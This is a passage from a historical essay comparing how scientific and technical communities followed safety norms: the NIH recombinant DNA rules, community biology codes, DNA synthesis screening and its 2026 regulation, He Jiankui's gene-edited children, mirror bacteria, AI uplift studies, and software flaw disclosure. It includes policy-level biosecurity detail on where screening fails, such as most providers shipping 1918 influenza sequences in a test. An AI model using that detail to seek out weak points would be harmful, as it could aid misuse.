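### The NIH guidelines

A new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules almost at once, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. These banned some experiments outright. For the rest, NIH specified how secure the laboratory had to be and how feeble the bacteria had to be. It defined four levels of physical containment:

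| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports, with further barriers around them |

Biological containment also had three levels. EK1 meant using K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, researchers weakened the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients it would not find outside the laboratory. They had to give NIH evidence that escaped bacteria would die. Riskier experiments needed a higher level of physical containment, biological containment, or both.

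The weakened bacteria were tougher than their designers believed. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues had repeated some of the tests and found that the disabled strains could live on nutrients from ordinary *E. coli* that had burst open. A laboratory could therefore have fully obeyed the rule and still had less protection than it expected.

### Why scientists obeyed

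The guidelines were never federal law, but an institution that broke them risked losing its NIH money, and each university had a biosafety committee to check the work. Baltimore estimated that NIH then supplied more than 90% of research funding. The first version bound only NIH-supported research, but other federal agencies soon agreed to impose it on the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, also required their grant holders to comply. An American academic could buy the enzymes from a catalogue but had almost nowhere to get a grant without accepting the rules, so funding was an even tighter chokepoint than motors were for the rocketeers.

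As Grace pointed out, funding conditions cannot fully explain the moratorium, because NIH had not yet imposed any. The NIH director did promise prompt action on the day Berg announced the committee's recommendations, and grant holders may have expected funding conditions to follow. But for those first seven months the norm depended mainly on reputation, in a field whose most eminent members had signed the letter.

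Scientists also feared that politicians would take over regulation of their work. Brenner warned at Asilomar that the public would condemn them if they did nothing and that legislation might follow. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, asked whether Harvard's planned laboratory was the answer to "Dr. Frankenstein's dream". The city council got the riskier research halted while a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, studied it. In February 1977 the city let the work go ahead under rules that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than NIH's.

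Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA research. One proposal would have punished violations with prison or fines of up to $50,000, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. While they were pending, however, one careless laboratory could have prompted a harsh law that applied to all the others. Laboratories therefore had a reason to restrain each other, much as rocket clubs had a reason to restrain a member who might lose them their launch field.

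The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus had become far harder to reach, because there were many more researchers and they competed more fiercely. Grace included field size among the factors that seemed to matter, but the only evidence she gave was Rees's opinion. The small size of the field is a plausible explanation for the moratorium but a less convincing one for the later rules, since Talbot reported that by 1983 thousands of laboratories around the world were using the technique.

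### Recorded breaches

Researchers complied less consistently with the guidelines than with the moratorium. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg, two researchers at UCSF, copied rat genes in a plasmid called pBR322. The NIH committee had approved the plasmid, but the director had not yet certified it, and the rules required both. NIH often relayed such decisions by telephone, and the office responsible described itself as "desperately understaffed".

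Everyone involved agreed that the breach began by mistake, but a long dispute followed over what the laboratory did once it knew. In Cook-Deegan's chronology, Ullrich learned on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified, confirmed on 2 March that he had copied the insulin gene, and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and in May his superiors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the breach.

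A reporter for *Science* revealed the violation in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that other scientists then asked how the group had finished so quickly under the rules when a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar experiments. Neither NIH nor the university punished anyone. The forbidden plasmid was safer than the permitted alternative, and NIH had certified it that July.

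The next accusation was against Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had served on the NIH committee and openly called the dangers imaginary. An environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement covering his work, and his grants for recombinant DNA stopped for five months. Investigators found missing paperwork but no unsafe practice, and the researchers in his laboratory agreed that he had followed the rules. Thomas had obeyed a norm he thought was pointless, which suggests that the funding condition worked even on people who did not believe in the dangers.

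Two more breaches occurred in 1980. Samuel Ian Kennedy, of the University of California, San Diego, acknowledged that he had accidentally copied a virus in violation of the guidelines, The Michigan Daily's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980) reported. Science News' *Gene-Splicer Quits UCSD* (1980), published two months later, presumably referred to him. Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The guidelines applied abroad if federal money had paid for the molecules, and Cline had also violated the rules that protect human subjects. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to his funding applications.

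Cook-Deegan counted only two known violations of the guidelines, one at UCSF and one by Cline. His careful history omitted the San Diego case, so other minor breaches may also have escaped notice. Compliance was probably high but not universal, and outsiders detected some of the breaches.

### Companies that did not have to comply

Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines, and many people expected them to. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH committee. Berg thought companies conformed more closely than almost any university.

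Berg's explanation was that companies had more to lose. Their plants stood in the middle of towns, and if the neighbours had learned that a company was ignoring the safety rules, they would have picketed it and might have shut it down. A secure laboratory cost less than a shutdown, and companies could afford one more easily than universities could. Many companies were also years behind in the science, so at first they gave up little by following the rules.

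In January 1980 NIH began letting companies voluntarily register their safety committees and submit experiments for approval, and promised to protect their trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees, and several had asked permission for production in volumes above 10 litres, which for certain experiments needed the NIH director's approval. They included makers of human insulin and growth hormone. Talbot did not report how many companies were using the technique, so the share that registered is unclear. The claim that all of them obeyed rests on Berg and Baltimore, neither of whom could inspect private laboratories.

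Cambridge, Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns made the guidelines compulsory, as did New York State and Maryland. Elsewhere, companies knew that Congress had considered extending the rules to them and might do so after an accident. Industry's record is good evidence that a norm can spread beyond the people it formally binds, but these firms had fixed premises, neighbours and a product they would eventually need to sell.

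### Why NIH loosened the rules

The Asilomar organisers had recommended starting with strict rules and relaxing them as knowledge grew. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH issued a major revision of its guidelines in December 1978, which lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. It then revised them about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more kinds of experiment and required advance approval for fewer.

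Commercial interest grew over the same years. Berg told an interviewer that the founding of Genentech, an early biotechnology company, and its first sale of stock ended the talk of a ban in Congress. The dates only partly fit this account. Genentech started in 1976 but did not sell shares to the public until October 1980, long after the 1977 bills had stalled and after NIH had made its largest revision. However, commercial interest predated the stock sale. Eli Lilly, then the main producer of insulin, had sent a representative to Asilomar.

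Academics were impatient too. The historian Yi (2025) found that by the late 1970s complaints about how regulation and patents affected scientific competition increasingly overshadowed concern about safety. Krimsky also doubted that the evidence was as strong as the people using it claimed. In his view, NIH's few risk experiments left some central questions unresolved, and no laboratory surveillance programmes checked whether the organisms were infecting staff.

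But NIH does not seem to have simply given way to industry. As it loosened the rules, it expanded its committee from 14 scientists to 25 members and reserved at least six places for people with expertise in fields such as law, public health and the environment. It also kept the 10-litre threshold, which affected manufacturers most, in the 1978 version. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1981 that the early fears of accidentally creating dangerous microbes had been largely unfounded, but that work on pathogens still needed strict controls. The growing evidence of safety probably explains most of the loosening, and impatience in universities and companies probably sped it up. The spread of the technique helped produce that evidence, because each laboratory that used it without incident made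 the original fear less credible.

### A danger that hardly existed

The feared accidents did not happen. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. This is the main reason for caution in drawing lessons from the episode. Grace concluded that the scientists achieved most of their immediate aims but did not avert a disaster, because there was almost certainly none to avert. Nobody knows whether the norm would have held if a dangerous organism had been easy to make and thousands of people had known how.

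Grace doubted that the precautions would have been enough against an extreme hazard. If organisms escaped about once a month, safety rules that halved the chance of an outbreak would halve the harm from a disease that caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay an outbreak that destroyed civilisation by only about a month. She was also unsure whether the scientists would have stopped much of their research indefinitely, given how much they wanted to continue it and how many of them thought science should be free of constraint.

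The moratorium was also short and narrow. Cook-Deegan compared it to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag. He thought researchers would have broken the later guidelines more often if the guidelines had been more burdensome or less flexible. Watson would have disputed that the burden was light, since he recalled that the moratorium and the rules together delayed his experiments by a couple of years. Mertz had given up a promising thesis project, and Baltimore set aside work on polio.

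A better reply to the objection that the danger was unreal is that the scientists of 1974 did not know this. Their conduct is therefore still evidence about whether researchers will obey a burdensome rule against a risk they cannot measure, though not about whether the rule prevents harm. But Berg told Grace that most members of his committee privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk. The temptation to cheat may therefore have been weak, since nobody had much reason to fear that a rival who cheated would cause a catastrophe. Whether or not the original fear was justified, the rules did teach biochemists to handle microbes safely, including natural ones that really were dangerous.

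Soviet weapons scientists had the capability but did not follow the norm. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that they had used recombinant DNA to engineer pathogens. A working group at Asilomar had called for a treaty against this, but the organisers had left weapons off the conference agenda because they felt they had no control over them. The NIH's funding conditions did not apply to military laboratories in Russia, and peer pressure had no force among scientists who published nothing.

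For most of this history the field was fairly small and had a dominant funder, and either might have sustained the norm. The later years are more informative, because recorded breaches remained rare even as the technique spread to thousands of laboratories. That favours the view that outside support matters more than how few people have the capability. But NIH was also loosening its requirements every year, which made compliance easier. And in 1982 most people who could splice genes presumably still worked for a university with grants to lose or a company with a reputation to protect, which is not true of everyone who uses the community laboratories that opened decades later.

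## Genetic engineering after the tools became cheap, 2000 to 2026

After 2000, genetic engineering reached people who had no grant, no job in the field and sometimes no biology degree. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that reading one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Writing DNA, or making a chosen sequence chemically, got cheaper more slowly. Around 2000, companies charged roughly $10 per base pair, the unit of DNA length. By 2020, some charged less than 10 cents. The price of a gene 1,000 base pairs long therefore fell from about $10,000 to under $100, and customers could order one from a website.

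Amateurs soon took up the cheaper tools. According to Kuiken (2020), do-it-yourself biologists held their first official American meeting in May 2008, and the first American community laboratories, where members share equipment, appeared in December 2010. *Safety*, a page on the movement's main website, DIYbio.org, described an informal network of more than 2,000 people. By about 2016 the site listed 72 local groups, 35 of them in the United States and Canada.

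### The community biologists' codes

The founders of DIYbio.org wanted to set rules before many people took up the hobby, and they named amateur rocketry among the communities they hoped to copy. In 2011 they held two congresses to draft a code of ethics. *Code of Ethics*, the movement's own record, lists delegates from five European countries at the London congress and from six regional groups at the San Francisco congress. Only a handful of community laboratories existed then, so much of the movement could take part.

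Both codes are very short. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) has seven principles, and its entire safety rule is "Adopt safe practices." The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) has the same rule and adds promises to be modest, to answer people's concerns and to remain accountable. Unlike the rocketeers' code, which told a teenager which motor to buy and how far away to stand, neither DIYbio code names a forbidden organism or a penalty, so it's hard to say what would count as a breach. Nobody has formally revised either one since.

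Practical advice came separately. In January 2013 DIYbio.org launched a service called Ask a Biosafety Expert, which ran for several years.

Almost nothing is known about compliance. The Synthetic Biology Project's *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* reported on a survey of 359 members of the movement, and SynBioBeta's *Friendly, Open, Innovative* highlighted the survey's finding that over 90% of respondents worked in group spaces. This is mildly reassuring because people who share a workspace can see what others are doing, but someone working alone on something alarming was unlikely to fill in the survey. In the best-known lapse, in 2017, Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits, injected himself with gene-editing material in front of a conference audience. California later required sellers of such kits to warn customers not to use them on themselves.

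The community laboratories' codes bound only those who chose to adopt them, and this limited coverage was their main weakness from the start. Their effect is unknown. Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak to a community laboratory, but this doesn't show that the codes worked, because most members were doing harmless projects that would have been safe without them.

### How companies screen DNA orders

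Amateurs and professionals can buy DNA from the same companies, which makes those companies a chokepoint. Software compares each order with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any worrying match. The company also checks who the customer is. It can ask what the DNA is for, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

Companies started screening orders for synthetic DNA without any legal requirement. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) names Blue Heron Biotech as one of the first, around the time of the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2002, scientists in New York built an infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, and one of them said he had meant it as a warning. In 2006 the *Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and many companies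 realised how badly a real incident would damage their reputation. Seven of them formed a consortium that summer, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five companies founded its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, in November 2009.

Congress had already made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime in 2004, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and manufacturers worried that an innocent sale might make them accomplices. They also hoped to get sensible regulation in place before an accident led to a bad law.

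Peer pressure seems to have worked while the industry was small. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper and faster system with no human experts. Critics objected that it would be weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies had withdrawn it by September. Both then helped found the consortium, whose protocol required expert review.

Falling DNA prices also strained the norm in another way, because experts' salaries did not fall with them. Suppose that checking one flagged order costs $50. That is 0.5% of the revenue from a gene that sells for $10,000, but half the revenue if the price falls to $100. Epstein and colleagues found that companies complained of this when the US government asked for comments in 2020. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) described the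 resulting free-rider problem. Firms that skip screening can charge less and deliver sooner, while those that screen pay for a benefit that everybody shares.

### Market share and test results

Estimates of screening coverage depend heavily on whether one counts market share or providers. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, put the consortium's share of the world market at about 80% and inferred that roughly one order in five goes unscreened. Zakaria and colleagues cited a map of more than 700 known providers, only 69 of which (about 10%) have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be true if the firms that screen are much larger than the rest. Some of the others may also screen without saying so.

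Market share is the right measure for careless or typical customers, who will probably go to a large company. The number of companies that don't screen matters more for someone with bad intentions, who can choose one of them. A norm can cover four fifths of a market and still leave hundreds of sellers outside it. Zakaria and colleagues thought most of these sellers were outside the norm because they had never faced a rule on screening, not because they opposed one.

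In the one large independent test, consortium members' screening mostly failed, and membership made almost no difference. Of the 38 providers tested, 36 shipped genetic material from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Twelve of the 13 consortium members did so, as did 24 of the 25 other providers.

The norm failed to prevent the shipments, probably while companies were still complying with it. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, had found that voluntary compliance with the government's guidance was pervasive, and the consortium's members may well have been following their own protocol when they shipped the material. One test with one virus can't show how often screening stops a real attempt, and a person who receives DNA still has most of the work left to do. But anyone who judged the norm by how many companies had signed up would have been badly misled.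 *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the funder Sentinel Bio, sets separate targets for 2030, that more than 80% of providers screen and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### Where the law stood in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who may buy only from certified suppliers |
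| United Kingdom | Guidance from October 2024; ministers considering a law | Nobody |
| European Union | Regulation proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; the proposal would bind all companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |

American policy went from advice to a funding condition, much as the rules on recombinant DNA had in the 1970s, but far more slowly. The government first published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told federally funded researchers that, from April 2025, they could buy only from companies that declared they were screening. A new president revoked the order behind that rule and asked for a replacement, which arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

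The new policy no longer relies on suppliers' own assurances. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify the screening software and test suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's laboratory and so could let buyers bypass suppliers. New machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

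These rules do not apply to anyone who takes no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but hoped it would push companies to screen every customer, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. It also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who was concerned about the many machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy these machines back but are not required to.

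Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, were more hopeful about the reach of American rules. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and a rule for the whole American market would require foreign companies to screen if they wanted to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins thought such a rule could plausibly affect about half of global orders. It would need legislation, and two bills were before Congress in November 2026.

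Britain has stayed with the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (DSIT, 2024), which the government's science department calls a set of baseline expectations. In *Genetics* (2026), a written parliamentary answer, the minister Vallance said the department was monitoring how many companies followed it. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that by August ministers were considering a legal requirement. The EU's proposal is the strictest of the three, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers first debated it in June 2026, and the Austrian Parliament lists a Council paper on it from 17 September.

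The DNA synthesis industry has mostly welcomed regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that in June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. This fits Olson's account of large groups, because a company that already pays for screening gains when the law makes its cheaper rivals pay too.

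### He Jiankui and the first gene-edited children

Scientists had also agreed not to change human genes in ways that children would inherit. This agreement began to matter in practice after 2012, when a tool called CRISPR made editing genes cheap and fairly easy. In early 2015 a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two of the organisers of the 1974 moratorium, urged colleagues to hold off on making such changes. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed.

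He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He edited embryos to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and twin girls were born. *MIT Technology Review* exposed the project in November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong. The Chinese authorities later confirmed the birth of a third child.

Several American scientists had known or suspected beforehand. Michael Deem of Rice University, He's former doctoral supervisor, worked with him on the project, although Deem's lawyers denied that he had done human research. Stephen Quake of Stanford, another former supervisor, knew of He's plans and heard about the pregnancy months before the news broke. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello also heard about the pregnancy and replied by email that he disapproved and did not want to be kept informed. Matthew Porteus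 of Stanford and Mark DeWitt of the University of California, Berkeley, said they had tried to talk He out of it. Stanford investigated its staff and found no misconduct.

A small group of eminent people knew about He's breach, or his plan for it, and had the standing to stop him or at least expose him, but none of them made it public. The problem was not that there were too many practitioners to watch. Detection does not deter breaches if the people who detect them stay silent. The norm covered what scientists should not do, but not what they should do about a colleague. Some also thought that He had ethical approval, which Chinese investigators later said he had forged.

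The norm was also less clear than it looked. In 2017 the US National Academies had concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited that report in his defence. Few others thought he had met the conditions, because doctors already had safer ways to stop an HIV-positive father from infecting his child.

He's peers quickly condemned him. More than 120 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the experiment crazy, the summit's organisers called it irresponsible, and no journal published his paper. His university dismissed him in January 2019 after a provincial government investigation, so that sanction came partly from the state. The state alone imposed the heaviest penalties. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and it convicted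 two collaborators. China then amended its criminal code to ban the implantation of edited embryos. After his release in 2022, He announced a new laboratory in Beijing, which suggests that his peers could damage his reputation but couldn't keep him out of science.

In this case compliance failed first, while coverage was still good. Scientists around the world knew of the norm, and He Jiankui had attended meetings about the ethics of embryo editing. Effect failed at the same time, because a single breach was enough to produce the outcome the norm existed to prevent. Yet CRISPR was by then in thousands of laboratories, and He's is the only confirmed case from those years. Law probably explains part of this. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov, reports that more than 70 countries have outlawed heritable editing. Attempting it also requires embryos, a fertility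 clinic and willing parents, which are much harder to obtain than the editing tool.

### Mirror life and Asilomar in 2025

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which they thought nobody would be able to make for at least ten years. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same version of each of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and natural predators could not digest it, so it might spread widely through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the attempt.

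Some of the signatories, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards such cells and gave the work up. This was a real sacrifice, but a modest one compared with abandoning a product or a nearly finished experiment. Nobody had investors to satisfy or a rival about to get there first. The proposal's main strength is its timing, because the field is small enough for its leading figures to know one another and depends on a limited number of funders. The timing also means that the norm is untested, since nobody can make such cells yet.

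Berg had expected this sort of agreement to become rare. In a passage reprinted in the Asimov essay, he argued 25 years later that the 1975 conference had worked because scientists acted before "an entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition developed". He thought that newer disputes were too mixed up with money, religion and deeply held values, and that another Asilomar would end in acrimony. Mirror life may be one of the few recent cases that meet his condition.

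About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, which tested his prediction. The agenda included mirror life and AI, as well as biological weapons, which the 1975 meeting had left out. The meeting didn't end in acrimony, but participants drafted separate appeals, which others could sign or ignore, rather than a single set of rules. NIH's grants had once given it power over American academics, but nobody had similar power over companies, amateurs and foreign laboratories.

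### Whether skill is still scarce

The ability to do harm may have spread much less than the fall in DNA prices would lead one to expect. Some researchers have long argued that the main limit on misuse is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't easily write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and the intent to kill, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. If these researchers are right, dangerous capability stayed scarce after the materials became cheap, and the norms described here deserve less credit for the absence of attacks.

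AI could weaken that barrier by helping people solve problems that once took years of training. In April 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test reported that expert virologists averaged 22% on hard laboratory questions within their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. In June 2026 Wormuth, the president of NTI, cited this kind of result as a reason to support mandatory screening. She wrote that AI now shares lessons that used to take researchers years to learn with a wider pool of users.

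However, a model that answers questions well may not help a novice do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted standard laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could not have detected a small benefit, but the result counts against the idea that models of that date could turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

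The trial is weaker evidence about late 2026, because the models have improved a great deal since. It also tested beginners, and AI may help people with some training in biology more. Mehta and Hopkins also pointed to automated laboratories, which could do some of the handwork. Lack of skill is probably less of a barrier than it was in 2020, though nobody has measured by how much. As that barrier falls, preventing misuse depends more on the companies that screen DNA orders.

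## Reporting software flaws, 1988 to 2026

People who look for security flaws in software have always been a varied group, including employees of large companies, students, and people known only by a pseudonym. Many of them nevertheless follow a norm called coordinated disclosure, under which they report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it only after a fix or an agreed deadline. The norm took more than twenty years of argument to settle, and the number of people looking for flaws kept growing during that time.

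The argument was hard because the details that help a maker fix a flaw also help an attacker write code that uses it to break in (an exploit). Silence is also unsafe, because a software flaw is already on people's computers when somebody finds it, and someone else may find it next week. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, could postpone an experiment.

### Private lists and Bugtraq

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. It got into several thousand computers through known flaws and weak passwords. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency had funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which took reports of flaws and passed them to the software's makers. It usually published nothing about a flaw until there was a fix.

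Insiders also traded flaws among themselves. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes Zardoz, an exclusive mailing list that began in 1989. Its more nervous members only hinted at what they had found. Some members replied that the list was useless without full details, and others that full details could fall into the wrong hands. Each position had merit, because any list detailed enough to help defenders was also worth stealing. Meanwhile, most people who ran computers on the internet belonged to neither these lists nor the criminals' own networks, and knew less about the flaws than members of either group.

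Bugtraq, a mailing list that anyone could read, opened in 1993. It became the main venue for full disclosure, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw, sometimes with a working exploit. *Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005) sets out the case for the practice, which was that users who knew about a flaw could switch off the affected program and that publicity forced the maker to produce a fix.

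Full disclosure also suited the security researchers who found flaws. Employers and customers judged them by the flaws they had found first, and a researcher who waited for a fix might lose the credit to somebody else. Reputation had helped to restrain the biologists, but it rewarded security researchers for publishing quickly, which worked against a norm of waiting.

### The first deadlines

By 1999 some finders were putting in writing how long they would wait before publishing a flaw. A group called the Nomad Mobile Research Center promised makers a month's notice before it published the most serious flaws. In 2000 someone calling himself "rain forest puppy" posted a policy to Bugtraq that let a finder publish if the maker didn't reply to a report within five working days. It set no deadline for a fix. Makers had been complaining that nobody gave them a chance, or that finders had broken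 some unwritten period of notice. The author had no official position or employer to give the policy authority, so people could only have adopted it because they found it reasonable.

CERT/CC adopted its own deadline that October. It would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed, though it would adjust the date in unusual cases. CERT/CC (2000) explained that people who found flaws and saw no responsible way to publish them often felt they had to go public to force the maker to act. It refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, they harmed far more people than they helped. It also thought 45 days was already hard for a large organisation to meet.

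A deadline gives the maker time to write a fix and guarantees the finder that the maker cannot suppress the report. It also solves an enforcement problem that other communities had to solve with inspectors or grants, because a maker that ignores a report is certain to be penalized when the finder publishes it. The finder needs no standing in any group to do this, so the pressure on makers grew with the number of finders. Nothing comparable restrained the finders, who could still publish on the first day or sell the flaw.

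### Microsoft's attack on "information anarchy"

The worms of 2001 drew public attention to a dispute among specialists about publishing software flaws. Code Red took over about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours that summer, and Nimda followed in September. In October, Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws (*It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, 2001). He wrote that each of the year's big worms had used a flaw for which somebody had published such instructions. Some worms used the same code and file names as the instructions.

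Culp also disputed the claim that publicizing flaws makes people protect themselves. Software makers had released fixes up to a year before some of the worms, but few users had installed them. He argued that administrators don't need to know how a flaw works, just as a person with a headache doesn't need to know how to cause one.

Culp compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Elias Levy, who had run Bugtraq for years, answered that the cinema really was on fire. Levy (2001) accused Culp of preferring an "information dictatorship". eWeek's editorial *Killing the Messenger* complained that Microsoft was blaming others for its own mistakes. Both sides had interests at stake, since Microsoft had written much of the flawed software and Bugtraq depended on people who published flaws.

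Culp had good evidence against publishing exploits but much less against publishing flaws. The matching file names are hard to explain unless the worm writers had copied the published code. But he conceded that skilled attackers would still write worms without help, and the fact that people hadn't installed the available fixes supported better updating as much as it supported silence. The two sides also disagreed less than they seemed to. Culp accepted that researchers should publish once a fix was ready, and CERT/CC already refused to hand out exploits. They still disagreed about exploit code and about what to do when a maker never produced a fix.

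The Slammer worm, which infected some 75,000 machines within minutes in January 2003, probably changed more researchers' minds about publishing exploit code than the essay did. David Litchfield had demonstrated an exploit for the same flaw at a conference the year before, and he realised that the worm's author might have used his code as a template. According to Duo, he began to question whether publishing sample code was worth it. Litchfield was respected for finding flaws and had no product to defend, so his doubts were harder to dismiss than Microsoft's.

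In 2010 Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who disagreed was irresponsible, with "coordinated disclosure". The new policy still favoured private reports, but Microsoft now accepted that if a maker did not respond, the finder should publish a warning with limited details. An international standard on how makers should receive reports followed in 2014. Neither side had won outright. CERT/CC later defended coordinated disclosure as a balance between telling everyone at once and telling nobody. Research had found neither to be best for society.

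### How well people followed it

Compliance is hard to measure because nobody keeps a register of finders. Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen, in *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*, searched a public archive of 36,191 exploits for entries that contained the words "disclose" or "contact". They found 4,867, or about 13%, and read them all. Some of the other finders may have told the maker without recording it, but the figure suggests that many people who published exploits gave little thought to the norm. The archive can't show how common such people were among all finders, because it omits those who never publish exploits.

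Ruohonen and colleagues described the waiting period as a norm that finders did not follow strictly. They also found that makers were still reluctant to deal with finders in the 2000s and early 2010s. The evidence comes from the finders' own logs, which presumably favour the finders, but many of them include dated messages that got no answer.

Some makers went to court instead. In 2005 Cisco took legal action against Mike Lynn, a researcher who had shown a conference how to run attack code on its routers, and had his slides cut from the printed proceedings. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a restraining order against three students who planned to talk about flaws in its tickets. The authority attached their slides and a technical report to its complaint, and both leaked online. Lawsuits like these punished people who had revealed their names, and gave others a reason to stay anonymous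 or to sell the flaws they found.

### Bounties, safe harbours and faster fixes

Money was one of several supports that made the norm easier to follow. In 2009 three well-known researchers announced "No More Free Bugs", arguing that finders spent days or weeks on work that software makers got for nothing. Google began paying for reports of flaws in its Chrome browser the next year, and such payments, called bug bounties, became common. Bounties motivate people whom reputation doesn't, because a stranger using a pseudonym can still collect one. But Herr, Schneier and Morris thought, in *Taking Stock* (2017), that nobody knew how bounties affected disclosure overall. A bounty might draw a finder away from the black market, or it might only pay someone who would have reported the flaw anyway.

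Legal safe harbours, which are promises not to sue or prosecute people who look for flaws in good faith, removed some of the legal risk. Many companies now include one in their bounty terms, on condition that the finder follows the program's rules, much like the conditions on the rocketeers' insurance. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law.

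Software makers also got better at delivering fixes. Culp had complained that nobody installed them, but this became less true once software began to update itself. Windows introduced a daily check for updates in 2000, which users had to switch on, and Chrome later checked every five hours by default. The sooner users installed a fix, the less harm publishing the flaw could do.

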